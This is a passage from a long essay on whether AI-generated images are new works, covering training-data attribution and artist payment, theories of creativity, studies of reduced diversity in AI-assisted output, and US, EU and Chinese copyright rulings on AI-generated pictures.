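| Similarity of CLIP descriptions | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Forgetting the generated picture (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues) | not tested | 4.7% |
| Random guess | 10% | 6.25% |

GUDA was the best of these methods, but on art it still picked out a different style from full retraining more than half the time. Murata and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already trained on a huge number of web pictures, extra training on 60 styles. Both GUDA and the retrained models removed a style only from that extra training, so anything the original model had learned about the style remained.

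Adding up the scores of individual pictures doesn't give a reliable score for the group, because the pictures' effects overlap. For example, a thousand duck pictures can each score zero, and so add up to zero, even when making a flyer requires one of them.

### Credit and payment

Even with accurate group attribution, a company may not know whom to pay, because nobody owns a style and the works that represent it may belong to thousands of people, living and dead.

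Removal tests have also shaped proposals for payment. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) notes that researchers usually define the value of a training example as how much less probable an output becomes when they remove that example. Attribution decay would make that value tiny for almost every work, so a company that paid by this formula would owe each artist almost nothing, even though it could not have built the model without their combined work.

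Economists have a better rule for this situation, the Shapley value. It is the average amount a contributor adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a duck on the flyer is worth £1,000 and any of the thousand ducks would do. The first duck to join adds the whole £1,000 and the rest add nothing. Each duck is equally likely to be first, so each is worth £1, whereas the removal test would value each at zero.

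Owners can exploit this rule when it pays groups. If three companies own the ducks, each gets a third of the money. If one of them moves half its ducks to a subsidiary, there are four owners, and that company collects half. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack and proposes a formula that pays for individual contributions however the owners divide their holdings. Paying by the amount of data is simpler, but *AME* (2026) points out that it ignores differences in value between contributors. All these formulas need either a trustworthy measure of value or an agreement to pay without one.

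Melcher argues that a trained model doesn't contain the information needed to pay people for particular outputs, so anyone who wants to pay artists has to keep records before training starts. The records would list which works the company took and which it had licensed. They wouldn't show which work influenced which picture, but they would show whose works the model as a whole depended on, which is enough to divide a common fund.

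Crediting a source can mean something looser than showing that it caused an output. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) defines attribution as giving appropriate credit to the people and sources behind a work, partly so that readers can judge whether to trust it. A chatbot that looks up a web page while answering can name that page. Participants at a workshop described by Authors Alliance (2026) favoured this kind of attribution and thought that trying to force attribution at the training stage would fail.

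James Grimmelmann, the law professor who argued jointly with Cooper that a model contains what it has memorised, told MIT that a working attribution method would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. The study gave him reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. Attribution scores would be weak evidence even if they improved. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a new scoring method, warns that scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment.

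Attribution decay could also reward companies for taking more work. Dai told Yavuz it was ironic that, for anyone who considers training an infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Dai and Gifford describe how a company could generate pictures repeatedly and keep only those with a small counterfactual radius. Gifford thinks companies ought to do this to show that their outputs don't derive from particular people's work. Melcher objects that this treats having an untraceable model as an achievement in compliance. The filter would protect an artist from having one work closely imitated, but a company that applied it to every picture could still depend on the unpaid work of all the artists in its training set.

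## What makes a work new

A critic can accept that most generated pictures don't depend on any single training work and still believe that something put together from existing parts is not a new work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong counterexample in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. For pictures and stories, much depends on what people mean by "new".

### New to whom

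In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with new, surprising and valuable things. An idea can be new to the person who has it, even if many others have had it before, or new to history, meaning that as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Although Shakespeare had already used the image, Boden calls the girl's remark truly imaginative. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had encouraged her to speak figuratively and had mentioned some of the key ideas.

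A user who prompts an image generator for a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream supplies all three ideas and the idea of combining them, while the generator supplies details such as the breed, the angle of the cap and the light. If the picture is new because of the combination, the user deserves most of the credit for its novelty.

For a generator, the nearest equivalent of "new to its maker" is "not in the training set". Researchers can check this when the training set is public, as they did with Stable Diffusion. Nobody can check every picture in history, so any claim that a picture is new in history is provisional. A memorised photograph is new in neither sense, while a generated picture that happens to match an unscanned sketch in somebody's drawer is new to the generator but not new in history. Near-copies make up a small share of the outputs that researchers have searched, so most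 generated pictures are new at least in the sense that they are not in the training set.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Combinational creativity, one of three kinds that Boden describes, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her examples include poetic imagery, analogies, collage, and cartoons that showed Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt because he was known to be fond of newts. People value a combination only if they can find some link between its parts, so a random pairing, which Boden compares to shaking marbles in a bag, isn't enough.

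Exploratory creativity means finding something in an existing style that nobody had noticed. People have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, but poets will always be able to write new sonnets. The portrait artists in London's Leicester Square are exploring when they draw a new face each day in their usual style.

Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can think of things the old rules made impossible. Boden's lecture *Creativity* (1994) gives two examples. Arnold Schoenberg abandoned the rule that a piece of music has a home key. The chemist August Kekulé pictured the benzene molecule as a closed ring when chemists had assumed it was an open string, which gave them a whole family of ring molecules to investigate.

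People who say that AI only recombines often mean that it will never transform an art form as Schoenberg transformed music. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to draw more original ideas out of language models, reports that the models are very good at recombining existing knowledge but seem less able to produce ideas that go beyond what they learned. This is a careful version of the critics' view, and it concerns only transformation. Their conclusion that generators create nothing new also denies that generators can make new work by combining or exploring, so it needs separate support.

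A standard that counted only transformative work as new would exclude much human work. Boden thinks Mozart's greatness lay in exploiting the unrealised potential of styles he inherited, rather than in transforming music. She says most scientists also work within a theory instead of changing it.

Loukides (2023), in *Creativity Isn't Just Remixing*, argues that Beethoven needed Haydn and Mozart but that nobody could derive Beethoven from them. Loukides predicts that an AI trained on those two composers would produce a rather dull amalgam, though this is not an experimental result. Even if the prediction is right, a dull symphony in the manner of Haydn and Mozart would still be a new symphony, as were the many that their forgotten contemporaries wrote.

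### People recombine too

The usual defence of generators is that people work in the same way. Set out step by step, the parity argument goes:

1. People make things by combining and altering what they have met before.
2. Some of the things they make this way are new works.
3. So combining and altering existing material doesn't prevent the result from being a new work.
4. At most, the recombination charge shows that generators combine and alter existing material.
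5. So the charge doesn't show that what generators make isn't new.

The classic source for the opening premise is *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume held that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience provide. To imagine a golden mountain, for example, a person joins the familiar ideas of gold and a mountain. Hume's list could almost describe clipart software, which lets users join, move, and resize items.

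Hume allowed one exception to his general rule, though he thought it too unusual to change the rule. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue but one, and looks at all the others arranged from dark to light. Hume thought this person would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade. Doing so is a form of interpolation, and a diffusion model can interpolate between two faces, while a clipart user can't interpolate between two drawings of dogs. With this exception, the mind Hume describes is therefore closer to a generator than to a clipart program.

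Loukides objects to Hume's premise in his essay. *Macbeth* draws on Holinshed's *Chronicles*, but Loukides finds Holinshed dull and says the play is worth reading because of what Shakespeare added. A follower of Hume would reply that Shakespeare took the rest from other books and from life. No one could refute that reply, because any addition might have come from some experience. The slogan that AI is just remixing has the same fault, because nobody has said how small the borrowed pieces may be.

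The argument needs only one kind of new work that people make entirely out of existing pieces, such as collage, rather than a premise as sweeping as Hume's. Hip-hop comes close, though its producers also add voices and beats. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026) credits producers who sampled James Brown's records with creating "new worlds of sound". It contrasts them with companies that take the world's art without consent and use it to produce endless cheap pictures, which the scholar Kate Crawford calls "slop". Scale and consent are serious grounds for complaint, but they don't decide whether a work is new.

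The parity argument only removes one reason for denying that generated pictures are new. It gives no reason to think that any of them is good, or that people and generators work alike inside. Some defenders go further, such as the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, who claims in a post that humans and AI create in fundamentally similar ways (Downes 2023). None of the argument's five steps depends on that claim.

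### Replies about the maker

Ted Chiang, who had earlier called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, proposed in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024) that art "results from making a lot of choices". Someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred and leaves most of the remaining decisions to the program.

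The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, replied that users can make many more choices by prompting repeatedly. By Chiang's count, a user who wrote a hundred different prompts of a hundred words would make as many choices as the story's author. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, took the middle position that AI art is real but not revolutionary.

Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig argue in *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* that people who draw think partly with their hands, and that much of what an expert knows can't be put into a prompt. They compare a novelist who prompts a model for a chapter to a busy politician who gives a ghostwriter a few highlights and receives a memoir.

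*The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* reports a prominent philosophical view that only agents who act intentionally can be creative, because people give credit for creativity. Hertzmann, who catalogued the analogies for AI art, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in a 2018 essay. He held that art is something social agents make for one another, so a computer can't be the author of any, however good its pictures look. On this view, the comparison with how people learn and create fails because a machine isn't a person.

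These replies may well be right, but they concern who or what made the picture, not what it is made from. Suppose a painter and a generator happened to produce identical pictures. Chiang could praise the painter's choices, and Hertzmann could call only the painter an artist. Neither judgement would depend on whether the generator had used patches, latent descriptions or whole photographs, since a generator that invented every pixel from nothing would still lack experience and intention.

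Critics who rely on these replies have therefore replaced the clipart argument with a different one, which reverses what the comparison implies. A person who makes a flyer from clipart picks each item for a reason, so by Chiang's standard the flyer has a better claim to be art than a picture made from a short prompt, even though every part of the flyer was ready-made.

In the ghostwriter example, the memoir is a new book even if the politician on the cover deserves little credit for it. The dispute is over whose work it is. A critic could also say that a generated picture is a new object but not a *work*, much as each snowflake is new and nobody made it. That position is coherent and doesn't need the novelty premise.

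### Whether "transformational" has a test

In November 2022 Matt Crosslin, who blogs about education and technology, wrote that AI could not yet produce "a unique, truly creative piece of artwork" by itself. Downes summed up this view as denial. In October 2023 Crosslin replied with three types of creativity that closely match Boden's, using examples from rap and heavy metal. He described blending the two genres as combinational and the band Anthrax's 1991 version of "Bring the Noise" as explorational. His transformational example was Rage Against the Machine, because a listener could hear something in the band's music that raised it above its influences. He added that combining sources is not the same as transcending them.

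Downes answered that Rage Against the Machine sounded to him like derivative noise, and that Crosslin had given no test for transformation except perhaps asking friends. To show how hard transformation is to judge, he imagined an AI that sorts a huge archive of dog barks into 1,600 types, pairs them with notes from 245 Scottish harpsichord players, and keeps the sequences that 15,000 paid listeners find pleasing. Nobody could say whether the result was transformational, because that depends on what listeners recognise and what surprises them.

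Boden's account supplies part of the missing test. She treats a style as a set of constraints, and a transformation as a change to one of the more basic ones. Researchers have written down such constraints for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses, as step-by-step rules for combining blocks. The rules generate the houses Wright built and new ones that look like his. Decisions about fireplaces come early, and many later decisions depend on them, while decisions about balconies come near the end. Changing the fireplace rule therefore alters the style more deeply than changing the balcony rule, and people could agree on this whether or not they like the houses.

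This test works only where somebody has written the rules down, and scholars may write them differently. Boden says that the line between exploring and transforming is not always clear. A villa in the style of the Renaissance architect Palladio, but with semicircular window bays that he never used, seems to her a tweak.

Breaking a basic rule is also easy. A cat walking along a piano keyboard abandons the home key as completely as Schoenberg did. Schoenberg's change mattered because other musicians came to value the new music and explored what it made possible, a process that Boden says can take years. Whether a work breaks a rule can be a matter of fact, but Downes is right that the value of breaking it depends on an audience.

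The fact that a generator's weights already determine what it can produce doesn't rule out transformation in principle. Boden's reply to the same objection about humans applies here too. Schoenberg's music was impossible under the rules of tonal music, but not relative to everything in his mind. By the same standard, a generator's output should be compared with the rules of a style, not with everything its weights allow. This argument doesn't show that an image generator has transformed a style, and the examples that defenders offer are usually combinations. In *Separate and Reassemble* (2024), the media theorist Lev Manovich describes asking Midjourney for an eighteenth-century etching in the style of an American comic artist, a Japanese painter and Pieter Bruegel the Elder. The mixture may be unprecedented, but Manovich chose it, and every style in it already existed.

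### Random pixels and a library of every image

Downes suggests measuring novelty by surprise, since an unlikely message carries more information than a likely one. Random pixels show why surprise can't be the only measure. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each usually with 256 possible levels. Filling them in at random almost certainly produces a grid that has never existed before, and specifying it takes about 6.3 million bits. The grid scores higher on surprise than any painting of the same size, but it is worthless and looks just like other random grids.

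A library of every possible picture of that size would hold a number of pictures about 1.9 million digits long. It would include a portrait of every person who will ever live, the dog in its cap, and every frame of every film not yet made. A few lines of code could list all the pictures in order, given unlimited time, but the person who wrote the code would not have created any of those portraits or films. Borges described a library like this for books, and Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig mention that the AI critic Gary Marcus has likened language models to it.

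A visitor needs a picture's shelf number to fetch it from this library. There are so many pictures that a typical shelf number would be 6.3 million bits long, as long as the complete list of the picture's pixels. Finding the picture takes as much information as drawing it, so the library contributes nothing and all the information comes from the visitor's selection.

A generated picture can be new even if it already lay somewhere in the model's latent space. The *Mona Lisa* was likewise in the library of every image before Leonardo painted it, and his painting was still a new work.

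With a generator, the selection happens in stages. Training sets the model's weights so that it tends to produce grids that look like pictures rather than static. Random noise, which nobody chooses, then settles most of the detail. The prompt narrows the result further. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, a prompt of a hundred words carries roughly 500 bits, while the finished picture takes several hundred thousand bits even as a JPEG. Chiang is therefore right, in terms of quantity, that the user decides very little.

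The objection that users determine little of the detail in a generated image is weaker than it looks, because a photographer also leaves most of the detail to the world in front of the lens. A few choices can also be good ones. Chiang himself describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E 2 and chose twenty for an exhibition. Keeping one picture in 5,000 takes only about 12 bits of selection, but those bits reflect Miller's judgement, unlike the random noise used to generate the images.

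Boden identified selection as the hard part in programs that evolved pictures by randomly changing their own rules. The programs changed the rules easily, but a person, often a gallery visitor, had to pick the best picture in each generation, because nobody could state their own aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them.

### Better stories that are more alike

A model that favours likely pictures and sentences may produce new work every time but with little variety. Critics who complain that AI makes nothing new may be reacting to this sameness, which shows only when many works are compared.

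Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. To measure how similar the stories were, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers describing its content and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group.

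| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness (such as being publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The help made the most difference to writers who scored low on a separate creativity test, and little difference to those who scored high. Readers judged the individual stories more novel, but the stories as a group were less varied.

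The study's design probably made the stories more alike. Everyone who wrote about the open seas received ideas from the same model and the same fixed prompt, and nobody could change the prompt or discuss the idea. The stories were also very short, and the writers were not professionals. Doshi and Hauser note these limits, and warn of a social dilemma in which each writer gains by using AI while stories as a whole become less varied.

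Other experiments had similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares students' and GPT-4's ideas for products for college students. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth by customers' stated interest in buying. Judges found GPT-4's ideas only slightly less novel, but as a set they were much more alike. The researchers also found less variety in AI ideas in data from three earlier studies.

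Terwiesch and colleagues also tested ways to make the models' ideas more varied. Newer models did better, but their ideas were still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models closed most of the gap, as did giving the model a random persona or design constraint each time, or generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100, which costs almost nothing. The sameness therefore depends partly on how people use the models. But *IDEAFix* found that models from different companies tended to produce similar ideas, which limits how much pooling can help.

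The stage at which the AI helps also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native speakers write metaphors in English. When the AI suggested the metaphors, the collection became less varied. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors were about as varied as those written without AI, although the wording of the explanations became more alike.

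Dong and Yakura then tried to replace the writers with language models playing people of the same backgrounds. The best of these simulations reached 75.3% of the variety of the unaided writers. Increasing the models' randomness added variety only up to a point. One model got past the plateau that the others reached, but by then about one word in seven was gibberish, so its text, like the grid of random pixels, was more varied but made less sense.

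The loss of variety is greater when more people use the same AI, according to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026). Letting people and AI interact in smaller steps, and giving different people different AI agents, helped preserve variety.

### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, so that the two could run without people. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts, at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

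The subjects drifted quickly. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues called the result "visual elevator music". Adding randomness made each step larger, but the runs still ended with much the same kinds of image. Another 16 pairings of generators and describers also drifted towards stock images.

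The figure of 12 groups is approximate. It comes from a method that sorts any collection into groups and then estimates how many are enough. The same method found 14 to 20 groups when the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The examples of converging runs are better evidence than the count.

The set-up encouraged drift as well. Each picture was generated from only a 50-word description of the previous one, and the generator would tend to fill in the missing details with whatever is typical. The researchers also told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured stormy skies and dramatic interiors. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of image generator for only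 0.2%.

Stories and pictures drift too when people pass them along a chain. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell stories and redraw pictures from memory, each working from the previous person's version, and the versions moved towards what the participants already expected. Hintze and colleagues point out that people who can respond to one another keep more variety than people who only pass a message on. Manovich gives a reason to expect machine versions to be blander, which is that training compresses pictures into general patterns and drops particular details, whereas modern artists tend to add rare and unexpected details to the patterns they use.

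Nobody retrained the models in these loops, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) introduced the study as a sign of what will happen once AI trains on its own output. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, which also rules out a shortage of parts as the cause. The model that drew the red room at the end of the run had drawn a politician with a newspaper near the start.

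## Originality and authorship in copyright law

Copyright doesn't depend on variety or merit. Someone who paints the thousandth stormy lighthouse owns the copyright in the painting, while someone who gets a strange and beautiful picture from Midjourney may own no copyright in it. The clipart comparison obscures this by confusing whether a picture infringes an earlier work with whether it is itself an original work with an author. Courts decide these questions separately, and a generated picture can lack an author whether or not it infringes.

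### What "original" means

The leading American case on originality is about a telephone directory. Rural, a small Kansas phone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas, and Feist copied them anyway. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled for Feist. It held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Rural had put a lot of work into its list, but putting names in alphabetical order was not creative.

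The Court also imagined two poets who, without knowing of each other, write the same poem. Neither poem would be novel, it said, but both would be original. This is close to Boden's idea of something new to the person who has it. Newness isn't enough for originality either, since a new grid of random pixels has no author. The U.S. Copyright Office doesn't consider novelty or artistic merit when it registers works, as it explains in a court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

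In the European Union, a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation. In 2009 the Court of Justice applied this test to eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles, which the Danish company Infopaq had stored. The court held that single words aren't anybody's creation, but that a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them, so even eleven words might qualify. In 2011 it held that a portrait photographer can put a personal touch on a picture by choosing the background, pose, lighting and framing.

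Both tests conflict with the novelty premise, and the European court found a writer's originality in how existing words are combined. But both tests also require a person to have done the combining.

### Who owns what on a clipart flyer

Someone who lays out a flyer with clipart of a dog, a cap and an ice cream cone can own the copyright in the selection and arrangement. A rival who copies the whole layout may infringe that copyright, but one who puts the same dog on a different flyer doesn't, because the copyright in the drawing belongs to whoever drew it. The protection can be very thin, and a single dog in the middle of the page with a date underneath may be too obvious an arrangement to protect, as alphabetical order is.

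The maker of a flyer needs permission to use copyrighted clipart, and a clipart publisher sells that permission with the booklet or disk. Under the US Copyright Act, if the maker uses an item unlawfully, copyright doesn't cover any part of the flyer that includes it. Openclipart's contributors waive their rights, so the maker needs no licence to use their drawings but still doesn't own them.

### Generated pictures as clipart that nobody drew

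The US Copyright Office has treated AI-generated pictures much like clipart. Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn* in September 2022. When the Office learned that Midjourney had produced the pictures, it replaced the registration in February 2023 with one that covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Someone who made a flyer with clipart would get the same result, except that clipart usually has an owner and, by the Office's reasoning, these pictures had none.

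The Office set out its general position in a January 2025 report. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), explains that copyright can protect a generator's output only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can do this by giving the generator their own drawing, if it remains visible in the result, or by creatively arranging or altering the output. The report concluded that, with the generators then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output.

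The day after announcing the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture by Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke. Keirsey started with a generated picture, then selected a region and had the software fill it with something new, about 35 times. The Office had refused registration but reversed its decision after Keirsey showed how he had put the picture together. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the generated material.

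Keirsey's picture has a better claim to copyright than most generated images because Keirsey chose the pieces and decided where each one went, much as a person using a clipart library does. This is awkward for critics who use "collage" to mean that nothing new has been made, because the collage is the part that American law recognises as somebody's work.

### Thaler and Allen

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the Copyright Office to register a picture and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in March 2025 that the author of a work must, in the first instance, be a human being. Much of the Copyright Act would otherwise make no sense, because it measures a copyright's term from the author's death and gives certain rights to the author's widow and children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in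 March 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Thaler's case left open how much a person has to contribute. According to *Thaler Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*, Thaler had conceded that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that the Colorado case *Allen v. Perlmutter* may provide guidance.

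Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. Allen chose one, asked for variations, chose again, then enlarged and retouched the result. The Copyright Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he gave up any claim to the rest. Allen refused and sued in September 2024.

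The Office argues in its brief that prompts are ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that the prompter resembles an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts. It points out that Midjourney drew twelve quite different pitchers for one prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", so the person who typed those words can't have determined what the pictures look like. It also quotes Midjourney's own guide, which warns that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. The Office gives no weight to Allen's 624 attempts, because the directory case established that effort doesn't earn copyright.

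Allen replies that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture. He relies on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges remarked that an artist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the result as their own. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises his complaint as an objection to a double standard. The Office answers that the engraver's slip is still the engraver's own, whereas Allen wants to adopt something Midjourney made. Allen conceded that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

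The Office's comparison with a commissioned painting is imperfect, because a commissioned painter owns a copyright and Midjourney can't, so refusing Allen doesn't protect anyone else's claim to the picture. But copyright law doesn't require every attractive object to have an author, as the shell shows, and the brief cites a court that refused copyright in a wildflower garden. The owl pitcher is the better argument for the Office. Allen's choice also determined less of the picture than the number of prompts suggests, since picking one picture out of about 2,500 supplies only about 11 bits of information.

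This argument weakens as users gain more control. The Office notes that the case doesn't concern models released from early 2025 onwards, which let users revise a picture by describing each change. Nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced what Midjourney did with the last one. Someone who tells a current generator to turn the dog's head, tilt the cap and move the light source is revising one picture, so a ruling against Allen wouldn't settle that person's claim.

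Both sides have filed their arguments, but the court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the dispute on 7 July 2026. The court is reviewing an agency's refusal of a single application, and an appeal is likely whatever it decides.

### A beagle on a skateboard

*Skater Beagle and the Puzzle of AI Creativity*, by Matthew Sag, describes a picture that looks creative but, in his view, has no author. Sag asked Anthropic's Claude to write a prompt for "an arresting image of a beagle on skateboard" and gave the prompt to Google's Gemini, which produced a picture of a joyful dog with its ears flying, racing down a steep city street at sunset. If Sag had painted it, nobody would doubt that he was its author. As it is, he thinks nobody owns the copyright.

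Sag considers where the picture's apparent creativity came from. He rules out the AI, because it has no intention to express anything, and himself, because he supplied only an idea. He also denies that the picture is a remix of the training images. He compares the model to a line drawn through a scatter of points. Where the line passes through a place with no point, its position is still implied by the data and by the choice of a straight line, since a curve through the same points would pass somewhere else. He argues that details such as the dog's ears likewise come from the range of pictures that the training set implies.

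This explains how a picture can look original even though nobody made the choices that usually produce originality. A viewer sees a particular angle, hill and sunset, and reasonably assumes that somebody chose them. Sag's account doesn't refute every version of the assembly premise, because small networks that combine patches of a few pixels also produce pictures that nobody planned.

Sag argues that someone who photographs a real beagle with a phone chooses the moment and the framing, and gets only a thin copyright in that view of the scene. Anyone else may still photograph the same dog, street and sunset. With a prompt, the gap between the idea and the finished picture is much larger, and the model fills nearly all of it. For a one-line prompt, this is a fair answer to the objection that pointing a phone takes no more thought than typing a sentence. Sag accepts that repeated, interactive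 work like Keirsey's will often amount to authorship, provided the user does more than pick the winner of "a beauty pageant of AI creations".

### A Chinese court decides differently

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a person who used Stable Diffusion owned the copyright in the picture it generated. The user, Li, had generated a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger, Liu, used it to illustrate a poem and removed the mark that identified Li's account. The court found that Li had expressed a personal aesthetic judgement by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the model's parameters, and adjusting both until the picture was satisfactory. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

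The Chinese and American judges agreed that an AI can't be an author, but disagreed about whether a person who writes and revises prompts contributes enough to the picture to be its author. A court that reasoned as the Beijing court did might well have ruled for Allen on the evidence he gave the Copyright Office.

### How people judge AI-assisted work

Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, in *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* (2025), tested whether ordinary people judge a picture less favourably if AI was used to make it. They told 235 students about Alex, a fictional digital artist who had made a picture and then used digital tools to produce new versions of it. Half read that Alex had made the first picture by hand, and the others that Alex had prompted an AI. DALL·E had in fact generated all of the first pictures. The students rated versions with no changes, slight changes to colour and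 contrast, or dramatic changes, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Change to the first picture | Adds new expression or meaning | Changes its essence | Creativity involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Slight | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Dramatic | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.49 |

Average creativity ratings differed little whether the students believed that a person (2.20) or an AI (2.08) had made the first picture. In a second study with 119 students, the time Alex supposedly spent on the first picture also made little difference. Creativity ratings were slightly lower for a hundred hours than for ten hours or less than one hour.

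Kamper and colleagues conclude that American policy treats AI as an "original sin" which later human work can't redeem, and that ordinary people disagree. Their experiment doesn't show this disagreement, because the students rated what Alex had added to the first picture, and the Copyright Office is willing to register what people add. It told Allen that his retouching showed new creative authorship, and refused him because he also claimed the rest of the picture. According to the Office, the picture's subjects, poses, composition and lighting barely changed after Midjourney produced it, so Allen's edits resemble the experiment's slight changes more than its dramatic ones. The study also didn't ask students to judge an untouched generated picture, which is the harder case for copyright. The study best supports a narrower point, that people give credit for visible changes and don't give less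 because an AI supplied the starting picture.

### Access and similarity

A picture can infringe someone else's copyright whether or not it has an author. In the United States, the copyright owner must first show that the picture's maker copied the earlier work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so the owner usually shows that the maker had access to the earlier work and that the two are similar in ways that suggest copying. The owner must then show that the maker took a substantial amount of protected expression, as opposed to an idea, a fact or a style.

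Copyright infringement doesn't require intent. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier hit, "He's So Fine", when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". The earlier song had been on the radio, so he had access to it. Access matters because someone who made an identical picture without ever encountering the original would not infringe. A work in a generator's training set is a comparable case, and access is sometimes easier to prove, because a list such as LAION's may show that the model trained on the work. But access alone doesn't prove that a particular output was copied.

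Many claims about AI outputs fail because the plaintiff cannot show enough similarity. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to base covers for Sandra Brown's novels on his work, because he had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. In another suit, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. The defendants argue that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", which copyright does not protect, as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. They also argue that training was lawful and that EVOX sued too late.

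A new work can still infringe copyright. Jeff Koons lost a case in 1992 over sculptures that reproduced a photograph of a couple holding puppies, although nobody had made such sculptures before. He won in 2006 over a painting that used images from advertisements, because the court found that he had given them a new purpose and that the use was fair. Copying is also not excused because a machine might have produced the same work. Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For* describes a court that rejected this argument from a defendant who had copied a work by Vedros. If a hypothetical AI version excused copying, copyright would protect only works that no person or machine could recreate.

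### The artists and the studios in court

The artists who made the collage argument in January 2023 are still waiting for a decision on it. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let them proceed with two theories: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works. According to the law journal NYU JIPEL, he noted that both theories depend on whether the systems contain the works in some form, and said he would return to this later. Whether they do is therefore a legal question as well as a technical one, and European courts have already answered it in different ways.

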